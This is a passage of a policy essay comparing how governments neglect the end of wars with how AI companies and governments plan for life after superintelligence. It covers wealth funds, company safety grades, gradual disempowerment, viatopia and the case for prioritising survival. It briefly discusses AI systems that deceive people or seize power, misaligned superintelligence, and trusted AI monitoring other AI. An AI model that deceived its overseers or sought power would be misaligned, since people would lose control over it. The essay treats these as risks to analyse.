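The leaders of AI companies have written more about money after advanced AI than about government. Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would pay the fund 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash, and every adult citizen would receive a portion. Altman estimated that after a decade this could give 250 million adults about $13,500 a year each, or almost $3.4 trillion in total.

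Amodei is more tentative about work in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects people to keep some economic role for a while by concentrating on whatever AI does relatively badly. In the long run, he thinks the present economy may stop making sense, and he suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He is bolder about politics, and hopes that democracies can turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage. He calls this result an "eternal 1991", a phrase that Amadori and colleagues quote.

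*Preparing for AI's economic impact*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, sorts policy ideas by how severe the disruption might be. Governments could pay for retraining in almost any case. They could tax computing or the output of AI systems if many people lost their jobs, and set up national wealth funds with stakes in AI if the change was very fast. This outline of a contingency plan suits an uncertain future better than Altman's single scheme.

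These proposals count against MacAskill's claim, because the companies' leaders have clearly considered how people would live if AI did most of the work. But a company cannot levy a tax, so legislatures would have to do nearly all the work of enacting these proposals. The proposals also assume that a functioning government will still be able to tax the companies that own the world's most powerful technology. *AI 2040* questions this assumption, arguing that if the companies managed to align their systems, a tiny group of people could control the world's only superintelligences and have options that amounted to taking over the world.

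### What outside reviewers think of the companies' plans

The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on safety for the July 2026 edition of its index. "Existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity, was the weakest of the six subjects. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese companies an F. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which scored higher mostly for their own research and their support of outside researchers.

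The grades have risen slightly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a table of the grades from summer 2025, when Anthropic had a D, Google DeepMind a D− and OpenAI an F. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta softened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to the reviewers' findings reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

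The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, and several of its reviewers have publicly warned of extinction, so it is not a neutral judge. It relies mainly on public documents, so a company with a good private plan would get little credit for it. The timing was also unlucky for OpenAI, which published its plan on 8 June, five days after the reviewers received their evidence.

The index's grades are also a weaker measure of planning for the aftermath than they might seem. It grades existential safety on four things: the company's strategy, its monitoring and control of its own systems, its technical research, and its support for outside researchers. All four are mainly about whether the company can keep control of what it builds, so a company could probably earn an A without considering who would govern after it succeeded.

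## How far does the comparison between war and AI hold?

AI companies and governments have published little about who would govern after superintelligence, but their reasons may differ from those of the generals and ministers who neglected how wars end. In war, the aftermath seemed far away, leaders had already committed to fighting, different offices handled different phases, and officials could lose their jobs for giving an honest estimate. The evidence that the same causes affect AI developers and officials is uneven, and much of it comes from bloggers and unnamed sources.

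### Distance in time

Distance was already the least secure explanation for why planners neglect how wars end, because the experiments behind construal level theory replicated poorly. It is weaker still for AI, because many of the people building superintelligence do not think it is far away. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that people in San Francisco discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, as perhaps only a few months off. If distance made people vague, they should have become more definite about the aftermath by now. Yet Teslo complains that they give no clear account of the future they are taking such risks for.

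Teslo wrote this after three weeks in the city, so it is only an impression. The published plans are slight evidence against it. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the most detailed of them on the aftermath, when superintelligence seemed closer than ever. Perhaps its nearness made people more practical, or perhaps the subject was getting more attention. The claim that distance causes neglect in AI will remain conjecture until someone asks the same developers year after year what they expect to happen after superintelligence arrives.

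### Commitment to a chosen course

Other remarks also suggest that people in the industry feel they can't turn back. An employee of a big AI company told Teslo that he would not choose rule by a benevolent AI but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point". *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, who wrote that organisations, whatever goal they start with, "converge to bringing it about faster". It also quotes Teslo as saying that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves.

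These remarks show that some builders feel committed, but the builders lack the confidence that an implemental mindset is supposed to bring. Teslo's acquaintances constantly discuss the chance of human extinction, and many put it at 10 percent or higher, so they sound more like the Japanese leaders of 1941.

Japan's leaders believed that waiting would leave them helpless, and AI companies may believe something similar about their rivals. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) suggests that each company may think it can secure the public benefit only by winning the race. If so, competition explains their commitment at least as well as psychology does. Companies that fear their rivals need an agreement with them, whereas a devil's advocate might help a company that is overconfident.

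### Divided responsibility

The division of responsibility is better documented. OpenAI wrote in a statement on the governance of superintelligence that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

Governments could design an arrangement for who would govern after superintelligence, but the American government has not visibly taken up the question. In October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its heads are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Trump promised that it would keep the United States in the lead, but he did not say what powers it would have (The News International, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). It adopted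 a charter within two weeks (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and is developing a process for reporting safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). None of these reported tasks concerns who would govern after superintelligence.

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had worked on such questions, in October 2024 and spread the staff among other teams, Fortune (2024) reported. In August 2026 it introduced a Strategic Futures team, whose main question, according to Ball (2026) in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, is how to restructure free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency. So at least one leading developer now pays people to think about the aftermath. But the team is small, and a company has no authority to restructure society. The team's position is a little like that of the State Department's experts in 2002, who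 could study postwar Iraq but could not give orders to anyone who would be there.

The idea that this division explains the gaps in the plans is conjecture. A single office in charge of everything might also neglect the aftermath. Rumsfeld had authority over both the invasion of Iraq and the reconstruction, but he did not connect them.

### The political cost of candour

Before the invasion of Iraq, officials avoided discussing the aftermath because doing so would weaken the case for war. AI executives, by contrast, talk constantly about catastrophe, and politicians want them to stop. Lawmakers and White House advisers told Curi in October 2026 that AI leaders were becoming a political liability. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, complained in a letter to Dario Amodei of his "panic-inducing commentary". Speaking frankly does hurt executives politically, but they have kept talking about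 the dangers of AI.

It may have more effect on what they say about life after advanced AI. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI after growing frustrated with limits on what his team could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites sources interviewed by WIRED, who said his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". The team studied the economic effects of AI, including the harmful ones, so its work bore directly on the aftermath. But one farewell message and a few anonymous sources can't establish that the company has a policy of suppressing such work.

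Support for handover, the idea that people should let a trusted AI take charge of humanity's future, is probably the view that would harm an executive most. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls the idea extremely unpopular with the public and repeats Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. In November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that executives at other companies were attacking the view that humanity should give superintelligent systems some power to make decisions, which sources called common inside Anthropic. Amodei denied supporting handover. Mowshowitz considers the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, while Williams thinks it conflicts with his writing and with what other leaders of the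 company have said. An executive who did favour handover would have a good reason to keep quiet, but there is no proof that anyone is doing so.

AI companies do plan in private for one kind of aftermath. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been working through how the public and politicians might revolt after an AI catastrophe. The executives expect a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable. The planning for Iraq was similarly uneven, because planners prepared more carefully for a humanitarian disaster than for other outcomes.

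### Losing influence without a takeover

In war there is usually a moment when one side knows it has lost, but there may be no such moment with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger that people will lose their influence over society little by little, without any AI system seizing power.

According to the argument, institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of this work, institutions can carry on with fewer people and have less reason to look after them. People may still vote and shop, but doing so gives them less control over institutions than before. These losses reinforce one another, because whoever has the wealth can influence laws and culture, and new laws and tastes can then shift more wealth to AI.

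Suppose farmers pay 80 of every 100 coins that Karsk's treasury collects. If they strike over the price of grain, the government has to negotiate. Then a few companies introduce machines that farm more cheaply, and within ten years the farmers pay only 10 of every 100 coins. They still have the same number of votes, but a strike now costs the treasury an eighth as much. Each landowner had a good reason to buy the machines, and nobody set out to weaken the farmers.

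According to 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, people could lose power even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking it. A company could therefore solve the problem at the centre of most transition plans and still leave people with little say. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this loss of power.

There is little evidence yet that disempowerment has begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of it in real conversations with chatbots, such as people acting against their own values. It suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants well before they compete with independent AI systems. Those teams could drive out people who work alone if their work is more efficient, even if it reflects their members' values less well. Extending this from individual conversations to whole economies is conjecture.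 In a simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards, but these dates are also conjecture because they come from a simulation.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. They contain many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow the process. In reality, people would notice what was happening, disagree about it and organise. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. The present backlash partly supports this. Curi cites a recent poll in which most Americans said AI was bad for society, and Democratic politicians hope to win votes on the issue.

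Opposition helps only if the opponents still have some leverage. Karsk's farmers could have forced a compromise in the first years of the machines, but probably not in the tenth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to get it back. Jedlička's objection is strongest against the second part. People who lose influence may well recover it, as workers did during industrialisation, if they act before their labour stops mattering.

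With gradual disempowerment, planners would also struggle to tell when the aftermath had begun, which is rarely a problem in war. In 2003 everyone could see when Baghdad had fallen, even if nobody was ready for the next day. If people lose influence over decades, no single event will mark the change.

### No enemy to settle with

Most wars between states end in a negotiated agreement, so planners have to consider what the enemy will accept. A successful AI transition can happen without a defeated enemy. People have no opponent to bargain with if the systems are safe, and systems that take over may have no reason to offer terms.

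A government at war can say that it will learn from the fighting what terms it can get, which is one of the better excuses for leaving the ending open. AI developers do not have this excuse, because making their systems more capable does not teach them in the same way how people will want to be governed or how they should share the wealth.

People would still have to make settlements, but mostly with others they had never fought. States would have to agree with one another, and governments with companies. The better comparison is with the Allies in 1945, who had beaten Germany together and then had to decide what to do with Berlin. The Iraq War is also a close comparison, because the Americans never meant to make terms with Saddam Hussein.

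AI systems might become a party to the settlement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if digital beings had some freedom to pursue their goals openly, they would have less reason to deceive people or try to seize power. Granting them that freedom would resemble making a peace offer before any fighting. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that it could speed up gradual disempowerment or make a takeover easier, because the systems would start with more power.

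### Choices that can't be undone

Governments can often correct a bad ending to a war, although with terrible losses. The Americans dissolved the Iraqi army in 2003, built another, and changed their strategy in 2007. Governments might be unable to correct some early choices about AI. A group that used AI to seize a country could also use it to prevent anyone from removing them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most extreme example is space. Countries with a temporary technological lead have often made it last by taking land. Russia, for instance, increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-sixteenth century and 1900. They think a country or company could do the same by taking the resources of the solar system, and then those of other stars. By their estimate, sending small probes to ten billion galaxies at 99 percent of the speed of light would take at least as much energy as the sun gives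 off in somewhat under a minute. They also expect settled star systems to be easier to defend than to attack, so the first arrivals might keep them indefinitely. All this is speculation, and there is no relevant military experience to compare it with.

The possibility of permanent mistakes is a reason to prepare, but also a reason not to commit to a detailed plan that may be wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that governments agree, at least temporarily, to send no settlement probes beyond the solar system until people have had time to consider how to share what lies beyond it. Such an agreement would keep options open, but somebody would have to negotiate and enforce it. Doing nothing can keep a government's options open in a war, but with AI it may let the fastest party decide the outcome.

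### Leaving the aftermath to AI

Someone who applies Feith's defence based on uncertainty to AI can add that much better planners are coming. On this view, nobody needs to prepare now, because a safe superintelligence could plan the aftermath and a dangerous one would leave people no aftermath to plan for.

This is a better argument than Feith's, since nobody expected a far wiser planner to be available in Baghdad in April 2003. Many companies also seem to be relying on it. Mowshowitz sums up their position as "The Plan is No Plan", by which he means that they reject handover, talk about doing something democratic, and hope that people and wiser AI systems will work out the rest.

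MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the argument holds for some problems. For the others, they propose asking whether the problem will arise, or a chance to solve it will disappear, before superintelligence can help.

Drug discovery is a problem that can wait. If AI will soon find drugs much faster, chemists who search by hand today will help only the people who need treatment before then.

A few people could seize power using AI of intermediate ability, before more capable systems exist. They would then control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance.

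The United States and China may lose their chance to agree to share power once one of them wins the AI race. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, and the winner would hold all 100 units of power. Suppose also that each government's satisfaction is the square root of its share, so each extra unit matters less than the last. Without a deal, each expects a satisfaction of 0.5 × √100 = 5. If they agree beforehand that the loser will get 20 units, each expects 0.5 × √80 + 0.5 × √20, or about 6.7, so both should sign. But if the United States then wins, keeping the promise would lower its satisfaction from 10 to about 8.9, and it would no longer have a selfish reason to share, even if a superintelligent adviser could draft an excellent treaty.

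The deal also has to bind the winner, which is the difficulty Patell and Guest describe. The rest of the test has its own weakness, because it depends on guessing the order in which AI will acquire abilities. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late, so they see limited value in preparing for it now. If they are wrong, people will have put off a problem they needed to work on.

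Good advice also helps only if someone takes it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials already choose advisers partly for their loyalty, and that they may follow AI advice only when they like it. Procurement rules and privacy worries could also keep the best systems out of government offices. Capable AI might therefore help a lot when plans are missing or untested, but much less when a plan exists and goes unused. In February 2003, for example, General McKiernan already had a warning about Phase IV.

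Handing decisions over to AI would solve the problem of officials not using advice, because officials would no longer make the decisions. Scott Alexander, in an essay that Teslo quotes, says that if people could be sure a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks how most of humanity would give its consent. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wants people to stay in control by using trusted AI systems to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Both the most ambitious and the most cautious forms of delegation therefore depend on a step that nobody has worked out.

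### Viatopia as a waystation

For the problems that can't wait, planners need some idea of what they are aiming at. In a January 2026 essay for Forethought, MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, an intermediate state in which society is on course for a nearly best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He coined the word to mean "by way of this place".

MacAskill contrasts it with two other approaches. The first is to decide what the perfect society looks like and aim for it, as utopians do. But past utopias mostly look terrible to later generations, and ours probably would too. The second is to solve the most urgent problems one by one, with no particular end state in mind, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks this works well in ordinary times but gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, a government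 couldn't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make wiser decisions.

MacAskill's alternative resembles advising lost hikers to climb to higher ground, where they can see more even though they may not know where they should end up. His provisional list of conditions includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions for choosing well, such as keeping many futures possible and holding debates that better arguments tend to win. In the terms used for war, these conditions are closer to prepared capacity than to an end state.

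Two of the conditions for a viatopia are in tension. It should keep options open, but it should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. Somebody has to decide which arrangements to protect, and that decision will close off some futures. In his list, which is only a first sketch, MacAskill does not say who would decide.

People may also not want to stop at a waystation. Arel supports Deep Reflection, his term for a thorough inquiry into the best achievable future, but thinks persuading people is perhaps the main difficulty. They would have to agree to hold the inquiry before making changes that are hard to reverse, and then act on its conclusions. Most people do not care much about optimising the distant future. Some will be impatient to expand, some will reject the idea of moral progress, and a country that waits alone may fall behind.

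Arel offers viatopia as a way around this difficulty. It could begin by giving everyone security, health and plenty, which most people already want, and let interest in larger questions grow from there. People who prefer a modest life could be guaranteed that they can keep it. This might persuade the public, but it is less likely to persuade groups that expect to win by moving first. It also relies on abundance arriving before the hard decisions, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of those decisions to come first. A politician today would also have trouble campaigning for a waystation, because he would have to explain what it leads to.

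The Iraqi Interim Authority was a more modest waystation than a viatopia, and events made it obsolete within about two months. A viatopia would need some protection against the same outcome.

### The case for survival first

The best defence of plans that stop at the decisive moment is that nothing may come after it. If a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will need a citizens' dividend or a law of space. People who could work on either survival or what follows it should then work on survival, just as a general facing a dangerous battle may be right to keep his trucks for the attack.

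How far this argument goes depends on the chance *s* that humanity gets safely through the decisive moment, and on the value *v* of the future if it does, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best achievable future is 1. The expected value of the future is then *s* × *v*. Raising *s* by 0.01 adds 0.01 × *v*, while raising *v* by 0.01 adds 0.01 × *s*. If both improvements take the same effort, people should work on whichever number is lower.

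| Chance of survival (*s*) | Quality of the future (*v*) | Gain from one more point of survival | Gain from one more point of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not has a strong case for concentrating on survival. To justify the same focus, a person who puts the risk at 10 percent, as many of Teslo's acquaintances do, must also believe that if people survive, the future will be more than 90 percent as good as it could be. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this all-or-nothing view, and gradual disempowerment is one reason to doubt it.

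Improving the odds of survival and improving the aftermath may take different amounts of effort, and either could be easier. Few people have worked on the aftermath, so the first steps may be easy. But AI safety researchers can run experiments, whereas nobody can run an experiment on who should govern in 2050. Extinction is also permanent, while later generations might repair a disappointing future. This favours working on survival, unless early choices can also lock in a bad outcome.

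The argument is weaker where work on the aftermath takes no people or time from work on survival. A lawyer who drafts rules for property in space, for example, would not otherwise be studying how to align AI systems. The two kinds of work compete more seriously for the attention of a president, who may have time for only one treaty.

Sometimes expectations about the aftermath also affect the chance of survival. A believable American promise of restraint would give China less reason to cut corners on safety or to attack first, so planners who care only about getting through the decisive moment may still have to discuss what follows it.

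Slowing down would help with both. Kokotajlo told Axios that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems". But during the delay, people would die of diseases that an earlier superintelligence might have cured. Planners might also fail to use the extra time. The Pentagon had four years between the Desert Crossing war game and the invasion of Iraq, and still planned poorly for the aftermath.
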